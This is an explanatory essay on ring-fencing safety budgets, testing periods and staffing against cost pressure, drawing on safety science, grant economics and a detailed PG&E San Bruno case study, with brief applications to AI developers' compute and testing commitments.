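# Ring-Fencing Safety Margins Against Cost and Schedule Pressure

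## What a ring-fenced safety margin is

Ring-fencing a safety margin means setting a rule that reserves part of an organisation's spare capacity for safety, even when managers run short of money or time. Hazardous industries do this in several ways. A maritime authority sets the minimum crew a ship needs to go to sea, and a drug regulator may want months of follow-up on trial volunteers before it licenses a vaccine. Some recent proposals would extend the idea to the companies that build the most capable AI models, for example by reserving a share of their computing power for safety research.

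Ring-fencing is a term from finance. Oxford Learner's Dictionaries defines a *ring fence* as protection that keeps a sum of money for its intended purpose, then extends the term to anything that people may use only for one purpose. North Somerset Council, an English local authority, gives a typical example on its website: it can spend a government grant for a scheme only on that scheme, and it returns what is left if it cannot deliver the scheme.

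An imaginary chemical plant illustrates the other terms. The plant cools a vessel whose contents sit at 150°C and decompose violently at about 190°C. That gap of about 40°C is a safety margin, the distance between normal operation and the point where harm becomes likely. The plant also has two pumps when one is enough to cool the vessel, five inspectors when four can finish the year's checks, and four weeks scheduled for an annual maintenance shutdown that needs three. The extra pump, inspector and week are slack, which means money, time, people or equipment beyond what today's output needs, available when something goes wrong.

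Margin and slack tend to disappear together, but they are different. The margin is the plant's distance from unsafe conditions, and slack is the spare resources it uses to maintain that distance when a pump seizes or an inspector finds a crack that will take six days to weld. Slack has to be usable at short notice, so a spare pump lying in pieces in the storeroom would not help. For this reason, the Stockholm School of Economics, in *How “slack” helps nonprofits stay resilient and true to their mission*, prefers the term "tappable" slack.

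Much of the slack in a workplace is accidental. The Drucker Forum's *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management* describes the unofficial stockpiles that build up around a factory and keep production going through small supply problems. Nobody decided to have them, so they aren't in any plan, and a manager looking for waste will find them first.

### Why spare capacity disappears

Cutting slack produces an immediate, measurable saving. If the plant sells its second pump, it stops paying for the pump's upkeep this quarter. Often the plant can use up its slack without selling anything. If it runs both pumps together to make more product, the second pump is still on the inventory but is no longer spare. Likewise, the fifth inspector can do the paperwork for a new customer, and the sales department will always have a use for the fourth week.

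Selling a spare pump raises the probability of an accident, but any loss comes later, perhaps to somebody else. Suppose the working pump fails about once every two years, and that without a spare the plant then depends on an emergency system that fails one time in twenty. Selling the spare adds an accident risk of roughly one in forty each year. If the accident would cost £10 million, the expected cost is £250,000 a year, against perhaps £80,000 saved in upkeep. Selling is a bad trade, but a manager who sells the spare and moves on after three years has about a 93 per cent chance of leaving with the savings on record and no accident.

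The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen turned this lopsidedness into a general model of how organisations fail. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Past the first, the firm goes broke, and past the second, the work is more than the staff will bear. The third is the limit of acceptable performance, beyond which an error may lead to an irreversible accident. Inside the space, people constantly vary their methods, trying a shortcut or a different order, and Rasmussen compares this movement to the jostling of gas molecules.

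Management pushes the work towards lower cost, and staff reasonably look for the way that takes least effort. Everyday variation in how people work would have no consistent direction without these pressures, but both push it towards the limit of acceptable performance. The work moves that way through many small, sensible adjustments, without anyone choosing to be less safe.

People fail to notice a lost protection partly because of good engineering. Designers of hazardous plants install several independent protections so that one can fail without disaster. As a result, Rasmussen points out, a breach of one protection has "no immediate, visible effect". The chemical plant looks the same with one pump as with two, as long as that pump runs. How far each person can safely go also depends on what others have already done. Postponing a test of the emergency system may be a small, defensible decision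 if there is a spare pump, but the engineer may not have been told that the purchasing department sold it. Rasmussen thought that once an accident was set up in this way, removing any one trigger would only have left another to cause it.

Rasmussen's evidence was largely accident reports, including those on the Bhopal chemical leak and the Zeebrugge ferry disaster. This is a weakness because accident reports leave out organisations that drifted towards an accident and then recovered, so they cannot show how common drift is or how fast it happens. Marcus and Nichols, two management researchers, provide a partial check. They studied two nuclear power plants over several years and concluded that organisations can drift towards disaster unless they keep enough resources spread around to learn from unusual events. The sample is small, but the finding ties drift to slack more directly than Rasmussen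 did.

Rasmussen doubted that widening the margin was a good remedy. He argued that people adapt to extra room, citing anti-lock car brakes and ships' radar, and expected generous margins to "deteriorate in unpredictable ways under pressure". Safety campaigns counter that pressure only while they continue. He preferred to show people where the boundary lies and let them practise working near it.

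This is a serious objection to margins that anyone may use up, but it has less force against a fence, which leaves the margin's width alone and stops managers from using it. Rasmussen's own remedy also requires someone to know where the boundary is. Chemists can measure the temperature at which a compound decomposes, but he conceded that for very rare and very large accidents, designers cannot learn from past cases and have to rely on predictive models. Prediction is also poor for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) finds that results on standard tests do not reliably predict real-world risk, and that even developers struggle to foresee what a new model will be able to do. Where nobody can locate the boundary, the case for keeping a reserve is probably stronger. Part of Rasmussen's worry still applies, though, because managers adapt to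 fences too. They can cut safety work that no rule protects (substitution), or count ordinary work as safety work (relabelling).

### Four kinds of protection

A dedicated safety budget protects money. The plant might have to set aside £400,000 a year for inspection and repair. Whoever allows or supplies the money usually sets the amount. This could be a regulator that lets a utility charge its customers for safety work, or a department that makes a grant. The condition about unspent money is important, as it is in North Somerset, because a manager who may keep what he does not spend has a reason to spend little. A regulator can lower the amount at its next review, but where a company sets its own safety budget, the finance director can lower it at any time.

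A minimum testing period protects time by setting a floor, which is a minimum amount of a resource. A four-week floor on the annual shutdown would stop the plant restarting after three weeks, even if the crew had finished every job. Regulators set many such periods, and they can often grant a waiver, which is permission not to meet the floor in a particular case. A company under a regulator's floor will therefore press the people who grant waivers, while a company that chose its own period only has to persuade its chief executive.

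An independent safety function is harder to define, since it protects authority as well as staff and money. At the plant, the fifth inspector would work for head office, draw her salary from a budget the plant manager cannot touch, and have the power to shut the vessel down. Boards and legislatures create such units, and investigators recommended one for NASA after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. But nobody can specify a minimum amount of authority, so the people who set up the unit can weaken it without breaking any rule, by leaving its senior post empty or moving the unit down the organisation chart.

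Staffing floors require a minimum number or ratio of qualified people. A regulator normally writes the minimum into a regulation or licence, and can later waive it or change who counts as qualified. The plant's ordinary checks take four inspectors, so a floor of four would make sure those checks get done but would protect no slack. A floor of five would protect the spare inspector, but the plant would then break the rule when someone fell ill, even though covering for absences is what the spare inspector is for.

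### Promises, targets and general duties

Unlike weaker commitments, a ring-fence names a resource and usually an amount, and whoever wants the resource for something else cannot approve that use themselves.

A general duty to be safe has neither feature. A clause of American law that Rasmussen quotes obliges every employer to provide a workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm, but leaves the means to the employer. Rasmussen saw good reasons for such rules, since detailed regulations take six to ten years to write and the technology has changed by then. He also saw that they make safety one criterion among several in a company's everyday decisions, and he thought the separate safety department would become obsolete. A supporter of ring-fencing can accept that description and draw the opposite conclusion, because a criterion that competes with the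 deadline every day will sometimes lose. The two kinds of rule can be used together, with a general duty covering hazards that no rule-writer foresaw and ring-fences protecting the few resources that everybody can see will come under pressure.

A target specifies an amount but not what happens to someone who misses it. A plant manager who aims to keep five inspectors and ends the year with four only has to give head office a good explanation. A promise sounds firmer, but the person who made it can break it, and will be most tempted to in the very circumstances it was meant for.

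Ring-fencing has drawbacks. The plant's second pump ties up capital, and in a bad year, protecting the inspection budget shifts the whole cut to something else that may also matter for safety. A guest post for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, criticises ring-fences in public spending for their opportunity cost. It points to Sweden, where the cabinet once settled a difficult spending review before its members knew which departments they would run. A company would find this hard to copy because its managers already have their jobs.

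### Terms from AI development

An AI model is a computer program, and most current ones learn from data. A training run is the full process in which software repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that shape its output, until the model performs better on examples. An evaluation is a systematic assessment of what a model can do, how easily people can misuse it or what effects it might have. Developers evaluate models both before and after release. A minimum testing period at an AI company would protect evaluations, which take staff time and machine time.

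Compute is the computing power that all of this uses, meaning the chips and the software and data centres around them. Like the plant's second pump, it can be put to profitable use at any moment. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes how research to make models more capable, research to make them safer, and service to paying customers compete for the same chips. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" and says demand has historically exceeded supply. Gan also reports that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to safety research on superintelligent AI over four years. This was only a promise, because OpenAI chose the figure and kept control of the chips.

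A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, but definitions of the frontier vary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later rounds of training as well as the original run. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold, because the boundary moves with the technology. A fixed threshold is easier to enforce but will become outdated.

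*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only inside the organization that developed it. Employees may work with versions that lack the usual safeguards, and the system may be able to run code on the company's own servers. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model, which has advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it publicly in April 2026. A testing period that ended only at public release would have allowed internal use during those weeks before testing was complete.

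SB 53 also contains a kind of rule that is stronger than a promise but weaker than a ring-fence. Its requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and comply with a safety framework or face civil penalties. Delaney and colleagues observe that the law sets no minimum standard for the framework's contents. A developer whose framework specified four weeks of testing would break the law by releasing a model after three weeks, but it could legally shorten the period to three weeks if it published the revised framework with a justification within 30 days.

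## How protections bind, and how companies get round them

A floor binds only when it exceeds what the company would otherwise choose to spend. If that amount is d and the floor is F, a company that obeys the rule spends max(d, F). Suppose the chemical plant would choose to spend £500,000 on inspection in a good year and £320,000 in a bad one. A floor of £400,000 adds nothing in the good year and £80,000 in the bad one. A floor of £250,000 would not bind in either year, so the plant's owners might volunteer for it.

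Several prosperous years of perfect compliance are therefore poor evidence that a floor works, because the plant would have spent the money anyway. The useful evidence comes from lean years, and it has to cover more than the protected resource, because the formula leaves out whatever the company does elsewhere in response.

### Cutting the work that no floor protects

Suppose a company normally spends 100 on safety, 60 on inspection and 40 on engineering, but wants to spend only 70 in a lean year. With no rule, it might cut both by the same proportion. If a regulator requires it to spend at least 60 on inspection, it can comply and still spend only 70 by cutting engineering to 10.

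| | Inspection | Engineering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Lean year, no floor | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Lean year, floor of 60 on inspection | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Lean year, floor of 100 on the total | company decides | company decides | 100 |

The inspection floor has moved 18 from engineering to inspection without adding to safety spending. That may be an improvement if inspection was the more valuable work, but it may also leave the company with plenty of inspectors reporting cracks and almost nobody to design the repairs. A floor of 100 on the total prevents this, because the company has to find the missing 30 outside its safety budget. However, it lets the company choose the split and gives it a reason to classify more of its spending as safety spending.

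Rules about time have the same gap. A 30-day test with 10 testers is 300 tester-days of work. If the rule specifies only the 30 days, the company can halve the team and comply with 150. Requiring a minimum number of tester-days instead would prevent that, but 30 testers could then finish in ten days, and a seal that leaks only after three weeks under pressure would pass. To protect both the amount of work and the length of the test, the rule has to set a minimum for each.

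### How much substitution happens

Economists have studied a similar problem in grants from central to local government. A council that spends £10 million of its own money on schools might receive a further £1 million that it may spend only on schools. It can spend the whole grant on schools, cut its own school spending by £1 million and lower local taxes. An auditor would find that the whole grant went to schools, but the schools would still receive only £10 million in total. Such a grant is fungible, meaning that it can replace the council's own money.

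If councils always behaved like this, a grant would affect their spending about as much as a rise in residents' incomes. But *The Flypaper Effect* (Inman, 2008) reports that an extra dollar of residents' income raises government spending by 2 to 5 cents, while most estimates for an extra dollar of grants fall between 30 cents and a full dollar. The economist Arthur Okun called this the flypaper effect, because "money seems to stick where it hits". These estimates imply that recipients divert between nothing and about 70 cents of each grant dollar.

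Part of that spread depends on how long researchers track the spending. Inman describes a study by Nora Gordon of Title I, an American programme that gives school districts federal money based on how many poor children they have. In the first year after a change in the aid, each extra dollar raised school spending by a dollar. After three years the effect had gone, because districts had cut local taxes and so returned most of the new aid to voters. A reviewer who checked only after the first year would have concluded that the money was protected. The effect does not always fade, though. Swedish municipalities that received extra national aid spent all of it without cutting local taxes, and continued to do so.

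A state that is keen on roads will spend heavily on them and also lobby hard for road grants, so a simple comparison makes the grants look more effective than they are. *On the effects of intergovernmental grants* (Lago, Lago-Peñas and Martinez-Vazquez, 2024) reviews attempts to correct for this. In some early corrected studies the flypaper effect disappeared. Later ones found it again, though often smaller, and one estimated that American school districts' spending rose by 50 to 65 cents per dollar of state aid. The most recent studies use sudden jumps in the formulas that allocate grants, and those in Italy, the Netherlands and Germany found increases close to a full dollar per dollar of grant. The literature does not support a single figure, but it does rule out the assumption that substitution is always complete.

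Companies probably substitute more than these governments do. Courant, Gramlich and Rubinfeld (1979), in *The Stimulative Effects of Intergovernmental Grants*, attribute the flypaper effect to officials who find it easier to leave taxes alone when a grant arrives than to raise them when residents grow richer. Inman also favours a political explanation, in which voters cannot fully control the people who spend their money. He cites a study of New York school districts where the effect was complete in districts with more than 20,000 students and roughly absent in smaller ones. A finance director's position is closer to that of a small district, since she can see the whole budget and move money between departments without asking voters. She also has a stronger motive to substitute, because a floor usually makes a company spend its own money rather than a grant from somebody else.

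Legislators have tried to prevent substitution with maintenance-of-effort rules, which require grant recipients to keep up their own spending. These resemble the floor of 100 on the total. *Proposed Changes in Federal Matching and Maintenance of Effort Requirements* (1980), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, examined them together with matching rules, which make recipients contribute a share of the cost. It concluded that both often failed to secure a real commitment from state and local governments. Where they succeeded, they could distort local priorities and shut out needy recipients. GAO still thought maintenance-of-effort rules usually served a clear federal interest and wanted Congress to redesign them to prevent substitution better. The report is more than forty years old, but the trade-off remains. A rule strict enough to stop substitution when money is short also forces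 cuts to unprotected spending, and the people who write the rule seldom know what will be cut.

### Relabelling, waivers and old equipment

A company can also get round a ring-fence by relabelling other spending as protected spending. A Chinese policy gave large tax cuts to firms whose research and development spending passed a set share of their sales, so a firm just short of the threshold could gain a great deal by reporting slightly more. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) used tax records and a model of firms' choices to estimate that relabelled expenses made up 24.2 per cent of reported R&D. A 2017 summary of the work listed administrative costs among the relabelled items. The policy also led to some real research. Safety spending is probably at least as easy to relabel, because so much ordinary work has some bearing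 on safety. The chemical plant could count repainting its pipes as corrosion control, and an auditor would need considerable technical knowledge to challenge that.

Companies can get round the floor more openly by asking for a waiver. They have no reason to ask in years when they would have met the floor anyway, so requests come only when it binds. An official who grants them all leaves every company spending d, as if there were no rule. Each request may look reasonable by itself, and the official faces the same lopsided choice as the manager who sells the spare pump. Officials can resist the pressure to grant waivers by publishing each one with its reasons, giving it an end date and requiring some other protection in exchange.

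Exemptions for old equipment work like permanent waivers. Rule-writers often apply a new minimum standard only to new installations because upgrading existing ones is expensive. American rules, for example, long exempted older gas pipelines. But corrosion and outdated design tend to be worst in old equipment. The exemption also makes an old plant cheaper to run than a replacement, which gives its owner a reason to keep it longer. A testing rule for AI models would have the same weakness if it covered only new models and let developers treat a heavily updated model as an old one.

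### When the minimum becomes the norm

A spending floor can also lead companies to spend less than they would have chosen to. Evidence from outside safety comes from India, where a law that took effect for the 2015 fiscal year required companies above a profit threshold to spend at least 2 per cent of their average net profits on corporate social responsibility (CSR), which includes charitable giving. According to Oxford Law Blogs, a board committee had to set the company's policy and explain any failure to reach the target.

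Rajgopal and Tantri (2023), in *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?*, found that companies which had spent voluntarily before the law reduced their spending after it. The formula max(d, F) cannot produce this result if d stays fixed, since a company already above the floor should keep spending the same amount. Rajgopal and Tantri's explanation is that voluntary spending had been a signal that set these companies apart, and it lost that value once the law required it of everybody. The companies advertised more, probably to compensate, but their share prices and operating performance still fell. Columbia Business School quotes a senior executive who said that boards had stopped discussing what to do and instead asked "does it count as CSR".

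Gangopadhyay and Homroy, in *Do social policies foster innovation?*, also found significant bunching around the threshold, as we would expect if some companies kept their reported profits low enough to escape the law. This doesn't prove that the law failed, because companies that had spent little may have raised their spending by more than the generous ones cut theirs. Safety also differs from charity because preventing accidents saves a company from some of its own losses, whether or not anyone notices its efforts, so d should not fall as far. The risk of d falling is greatest for work that a company does partly to look more careful than its rivals, which may include some published safety testing by AI developers.

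### Rules that their authors can repeal

All these ways round a floor leave the rule in place. If the person it restrains also wrote it, he can simply change it.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained why this weakens a rule long before anyone repeals it. Their example is a flood plain where a government would prefer nobody to build. If people knew that the government would never pay for dams and levees there, they would stay away. But they know that once enough houses stand there, protecting them will be sensible, so they build and the government pays. Each of the government's decisions is the best available at the time, yet the outcome is worse than if a law had banned building at the start. The committee for the Nobel Prize in economics (2004) called this time consistency problem the article's key insight.

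The same thing can happen at the chemical plant. Head office requires a four-week shutdown but may change the rule whenever it likes. The sales department knows this and takes orders for the fourth week. When the crew finishes early, staying shut would leave equipment idle and customers angry, so head office lets the plant restart. That may even be the right decision by then. But if the sales department had believed head office would keep to the four weeks, it would not have taken the orders.

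This result can occur even when managers are far-sighted. Kydland and Prescott assume a policymaker who considers the whole future, knows the effects of each action and shares the public's goals. They show that choosing the best action at each moment gives the best overall result only if people's earlier behaviour does not depend on what they expect the policymaker to do later, or if that behaviour does not affect the outcome. Discretion may therefore serve a company well where it faces only corrosion and chemistry, which are unaffected by expectations, but it does badly where salespeople, investors and customers base their plans on the rule.

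A rule that nobody can change also has drawbacks, because the people who write safety rules know much less than the policymaker in this model. A new scanning method, for example, might cut a four-week inspection to two. One compromise is to let a rule's author change it only with notice, so that a shorter shutdown could start next year but could not be used to meet orders already taken.

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the American economist Thomas Schelling describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe he will not go above $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that costs him $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so his refusal is genuine. But the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, while threatening to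 sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. A safety rule has the same weakness if a company can persuade the person in charge of the rule to waive it. Schelling's remedies include making bets with many people, so that reaching them all is expensive, and using an agent whose instructions nobody can change in time, such as one who answers to a board that cannot meet for months.

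Reputation can serve as the pledge, but Schelling notes that the public then has to see both the original commitment and the final outcome. Inman reports that in Uganda, only 15 cents of each dollar of central government aid for schools initially reached them, because district officials kept the rest. After the allocations were published and village councils gained the power to monitor spending, 85 cents arrived. The two changes came together, so the case does not show how much of the gain came from publicity and how much from the councils' new power.

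Most real commitments are what *Commitment Tactics* (2009) calls partial, meaning that whoever made them can revoke them but bears some burden for doing so. California's SB 53, for example, requires public justification for weakening a safety framework. A company that thinks only of money will break a commitment when the saving, F − d, is greater than the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. Breaking the floor of 100 in the lean year saves the company 30, so if outsiders catch one breach in three, the penalty has to exceed 90 before such a company will comply.

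### Five questions to ask of any protection

1. Who sets it? A company that chooses its own floor can pick one that never binds. The figure to compare it with is what the company spent in its worst recent year, since an average hides the years that matter.
2. Who holds the resource? If the inspection money sits in the plant's general account, the manager can spend it and explain afterwards. If another office has to release it, he has to ask first.
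3. Who can waive it? This includes anyone who can rewrite the rule or redefine its terms, and it matters how quickly they can act. An official who needs a month to decide is of little use to a manager with a deadline on Friday.
4. Who outside can see a breach? Outsiders can easily check the dates of a 30-day test. To count the testers they need the company's own records, or somebody inside the building.
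5. What does a breach cost, and who pays? A fine that falls on shareholders four years later may mean little to a manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's output, while losing an operating licence would stop the output itself.

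## Safety budgets that may not be spent on anything else

For more than twenty years, California has been trying to stop Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) from keeping money that customers paid for safety work. PG&E supplies gas and electricity to about 16 million customers in the northern and central parts of the state. Auditors have examined its spending repeatedly since one of its pipelines exploded in 2010, so the public record covers years before and after the state tightened its rules.

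### How the money went unspent

Every few years, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) holds a general rate case, in which PG&E forecasts its costs and the commission decides how much the company may collect from customers. Flannelly (2026), who writes for the commission's Public Advocates Office, compares the result to a budget. If the company spends less than the commission allowed, shareholders keep the difference as extra profit, and if it spends more, they bear the loss.

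Under this arrangement, a company that finds a cheaper way to weld pipes earns more until a later rate case passes the saving to customers. But shareholders get the same reward if the company welds fewer pipes, and a regulator who sees only total spending cannot tell which has happened. International Business Times reported in *PG&E $183 million of unspent funds approved for pipeline fixes* that, between 1987 and 1999, PG&E spent $183 million less than the state had authorised for replacing old gas pipelines. When a member of Congress asked about the money, the commission did not know where it had gone.

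On 9 September 2010 a PG&E gas transmission pipeline exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, killing eight people, injuring dozens and destroying 38 homes. Hagan (2013), in *Reply Brief of the Consumer Protection and Safety Division*, argued that PG&E had laid defective pipe under the neighbourhood in 1956, then failed for decades to inspect it or keep adequate records. Hagan directed the California Public Utilities Commission's safety division, which was seeking a penalty. Two of the commission's judges later found that PG&E had committed 3,798 violations in running its transmission system, many lasting for years, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *PG&E Fined $1.4 Billion for San Bruno Explosion* (2014).

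### What the auditors found

The commission hired Overland Consulting to compare what PG&E had spent with what it had been allowed. Overland reported on gas transmission and storage in December 2011, and PG&E challenged the figures. Gary Harpster, who had managed the audit, accepted several of the company's corrections and gave revised totals in *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster* (2012).

| 1997–2010, $ million | Allowed | Spent | Shortfall |
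|---|---|---|---|
| Operations and maintenance | 1,021.0 | 981.1 | 39.9 |
| Capital (new and replacement equipment) | 1,733.1 | 1,616.5 | 116.7 |
| Total | 2,754.2 | 2,597.6 | 156.6 |

PG&E's total shortfall was just under 6 per cent of the allowance, but its spending varied widely from year to year. Capital spending was about a third below the allowance from 1997 to 2000, above it in 2001 and 2002, and 43 per cent below it in 2004. Spending on operations and maintenance was below the allowance in 12 of the 14 years.

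Over the same period, from 1999 to 2010, the business earned an average of 14.3 per cent a year on shareholders' equity, when the commission had allowed for between 10.6 and 11.4 per cent. Harpster put the surplus at $435 million, but $244 million of that came from higher revenue than the commission had planned for, not from unspent budgets. Nobody could trace a particular dollar from a neglected pipe to a dividend, but Harpster's figures show that PG&E collected money for a set amount of work, spent less on it, and made more profit than the commission had intended.

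PG&E's expert witness, Matthew O'Loughlin, disagreed. He calculated that PG&E had overspent by $19 million on operations and maintenance and by $262 million on capital. The consultancy Brattle reports in *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures* that its own study for the investigation also found spending at or above the authorised level, and that the staff's audit had deficiencies.

The two witnesses were $379 million apart on capital alone. Much of the disagreement was over how much the commission had allowed for each purpose. For some years the two sides had to work this out from old settlements, and they used different methods. They also disagreed about which costs to count. O'Loughlin included in PG&E's 2010 operating costs $22 million that the company had spent responding to the San Bruno explosion, which made it appear to have spent more on maintenance. Harpster excluded the $22 million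 because PG&E had incurred those costs by breaking safety rules.

Neither man was neutral, since Harpster was testifying for the division that was pursuing PG&E and O'Loughlin for PG&E itself. They nearly agreed on the surplus, which O'Loughlin put at about $480 million. Harpster's best argument is that if higher revenue explains only $244 million of it, lower costs should explain most of the rest. However, O'Loughlin put the extra revenue at more than twice that amount, so the argument depends on Harpster's revenue figure being right. Unless the regulator who sets up a ring-fence writes down an amount for each protected purpose and says what counts towards it, an audit ten years later turns into the same kind of dispute between experts.

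Overland's second audit covered distribution lines, the small pipes that bring gas to homes and businesses. The Associated Press reported in *Audit* that PG&E did not spend more than $50 million of the money for these lines between 1999 and 2010. Its distribution business earned an average return of 12.7 per cent from 2003 to 2010, against an authorised 11.3 per cent. Overland could not say exactly how PG&E had used the money. It blamed poor executive management and listed failures in staffing, training, supervision and record keeping. The Consumer Federation of California's *PG&E shorted gas-system safety, audit finds* reports that PG&E collected $202 million more for distribution from 2003 to 2010 than it was entitled to earn. Part of that was for billing and administration, so the full sum does not represent neglected safety work.

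PG&E disputed some of the findings and said that in recent years it had spent more on improving the system than it had received from customers. That may well have been true, but the audit covered 1999 to 2010, and heavy spending after a fatal explosion does not show what a company would spend in an ordinary year. Distribution lines can also cause deaths, as one did in Rancho Cordova in 2008.

The audits support the conclusion that the rules let PG&E profit from postponing work and left the regulator unable to see it happening. They don't prove that the unspent money caused the San Bruno explosion. The pipe had been in the ground since 1956, and because PG&E's records were poor, the company might have spent its whole allowance on other sections.

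### The penalty of 2015

In 2013 Hagan proposed that PG&E's shareholders pay for $2.25 billion of safety work on the gas system instead of a fine, because a fine would go to the state's general fund and would not repair any pipes. He thought the whole system needed $3 billion to $4 billion, but drew on Overland's work to argue that a larger penalty could weaken the company's finances enough to make its pipelines less safe.

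Hagan tried to block some of the ways money can be diverted from a protected budget. Outside auditors, chosen by his division and paid for by PG&E's shareholders, would check every expense. PG&E could not count its legal fees, compensation to victims, the cost of notifying customers, or work that the commission had already approved for customers to pay for. Counting that approved work would have let it present old plans as a new sacrifice. Hagan would have accepted any other genuine safety improvement to the gas system, leaving the company a good deal of freedom over what to fix first.

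Other parties wanted PG&E to pay a fine as well. The city of San Bruno asked for $1.25 billion and for shareholders to pay for the company's pipeline safety plan. PG&E called Hagan's $2.25 billion excessive. In September 2014 the commission's judges recommended a $1.4 billion penalty, of which $950 million would have gone to the state. The CPUC (2015) announced in March that its new president, Michael Picker, had proposed a larger total with much more for safety work, and the commission approved it in April.

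In 2015, California regulators fined PG&E $1.6 billion over the San Bruno blast, all of which shareholders had to pay. The total included $850 million for improving the gas transmission system, $400 million in rebates to gas customers, $300 million for the state and $50 million for other safety activities (Los Angeles Times, *California regulators fine PG&E a record $1.6 billion in San Bruno blast*, 2015). Picker's view was that a larger fine would have raised costs for customers (Insurance Journal, 2015).

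Most of the $850 million went to capital investment. *CPUC Penalizes PG&E $1.6 Billion for Pipeline Violations*, in Public Utilities Fortnightly, explains that a utility normally adds the cost of new equipment to its rate base, the investment on which customers pay it a return. If PG&E laid a $100 million pipeline that would last 40 years, and the commission allowed a return of 8 per cent, customers would normally pay $8 million in return and $2.5 million towards the cost of the pipe in the first year. Under the penalty, PG&E had to make the investments but keep their cost out of the rate base, so customers paid neither the return nor the cost. This was complicated to arrange, and a later PG&E filing shows that the commission settled the details only in December 2016.

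The penalty clearly changed who paid for the safety work, but it may have done little to increase the amount of work PG&E did. If Hagan was right that the system needed at least $3 billion of work, PG&E would eventually have had to do much of the $850 million worth anyway, at its customers' expense.

The commission that decided the matter was also under pressure. Its former president, Michael Peevey, and a serving commissioner, Michael Florio, took no part in the case after emails came to light in which PG&E had asked for different judges in a rate proceeding. San Bruno's mayor praised the size of the penalty but complained that the commission had not set up the independent panel the city wanted.

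### How a one-way balancing account works

Because a penalty happens only once, the commission uses one-way balancing accounts to stop PG&E from profiting on unspent safety money in ordinary years.

1. In the rate case, the commission allows a stated amount for one programme, such as testing old pipes.
2. Customers pay that amount through their bills, and the company records it in the account as a credit.
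3. The company records what it actually spends on the programme as a debit, and adds interest on the balance each month.
4. At the end of the period, usually several years, the company compares the two totals. It refunds any unspent money to customers, and shareholders pay for any overspending.

The CPUC's *Approval of Pacific Gas and Electric Company Advice Letters 4185-G* (2020) includes two worked examples from PG&E. In one, the commission allows 12, the company spends 10, and customers get 2 back. In the other, the commission allows 15 and the company spends 18 but can collect only 15.

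A two-way balancing account also returns unspent money, but it lets the company recover overspending from customers. The table shows what shareholders gain or lose under each arrangement when the commission allows 100.

| | Company spends 80 | Company spends 100 | Company spends 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No account | gain 20 | 0 | lose 20 |
| One-way account | 0 (customers get 20 back) | 0 | lose 20 |
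| Two-way account | 0 (customers get 20 back) | 0 | 0 (customers pay 20 more) |

If the allowance is A and spending is s, shareholders gain A − s with no account and min(0, A − s) with a one-way account. With a two-way account they neither gain nor lose, whatever the company spends.

The middle row shows the main weakness of a one-way account, which is that it sets no minimum on spending. A company that spends 80 and refunds 20 has followed the rule, and so has one that spends nothing and refunds everything. The account removes the profit from leaving pipes unrepaired but doesn't ensure that they are repaired. If PG&E is short of welders, it can still move them to a more urgent job and return the money.

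A one-way account even gives a cautious manager a small reason to underspend. Suppose costs are equally likely to come out 10 above plan or 10 below it. If he plans to spend the full budget of 100, he will spend 110 half the time, costing shareholders 10 when he does and 5 on average. If he plans to spend 90, he will spend either 80 or 100, and shareholders will lose nothing. A two-way account removes this incentive, but a company that can pass every extra dollar to its customers has little reason to look for a cheaper contractor.

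Capital is harder to protect than running costs. When a company buys equipment, customers pay part of the cost plus a return each year. If the company cancels a $10 million project, customers therefore get back from the account only the yearly charges they have paid towards it, which after a few years may be a small part of the $10 million.

### Where California used these accounts

According to Flannelly, the commission gave PG&E a one-way account for tree trimming in its 2003 rate case because the company had consistently spent less than it was allowed. By 2011 PG&E also had one for its pipeline integrity programme, which assesses the condition of its transmission lines. An internal PG&E email, *Cost Recording Clarification* (2011), shows that this account covered the programme's running costs but not its capital costs. Yet Overland found a capital shortfall almost three times as large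 as the one on operations and maintenance.

After San Bruno, a bill in the California Legislature (2011) would have extended the protection by requiring a one-way account for pipeline integrity expenses and for capital spent on maintaining and repairing transmission lines. The law now in force, *CA Pub Util Code Section 969* (Public.law), covers both kinds of spending and makes companies return unspent money with interest at the end of each rate period. But it requires only a "balancing account" and expressly allows the commission to choose a two-way one.

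The commission went further in its 2019 decision on PG&E's gas transmission business, creating seven new one-way accounts for 2019 to 2022 that covered about $638 million of spending (PG&E, *Advice Letter 4165-G*, 2019). The largest, at $261.5 million, was for testing pipes with pressurised water. Others covered corrosion, physical security and the rebuilding of control stations.

Seven separate accounts protect safety money better than one large account would. With a single account, PG&E could have spent the corrosion money on security and refunded nothing. Separate accounts make that substitution visible, because PG&E has to return any money left in the corrosion account to customers. But dividing the money also creates disputes. During the rate case, Sacramento's municipal utility complained that PG&E was using the accounts to charge some customers for local pipes they didn't use. The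 commission agreed and ordered a change, and PG&E proposed splitting the accounts into parts. The utility broadly supported the split but asked for worked examples of who would pay and who would get a refund, so PG&E wrote the two above.

### More spending, or only more visible spending

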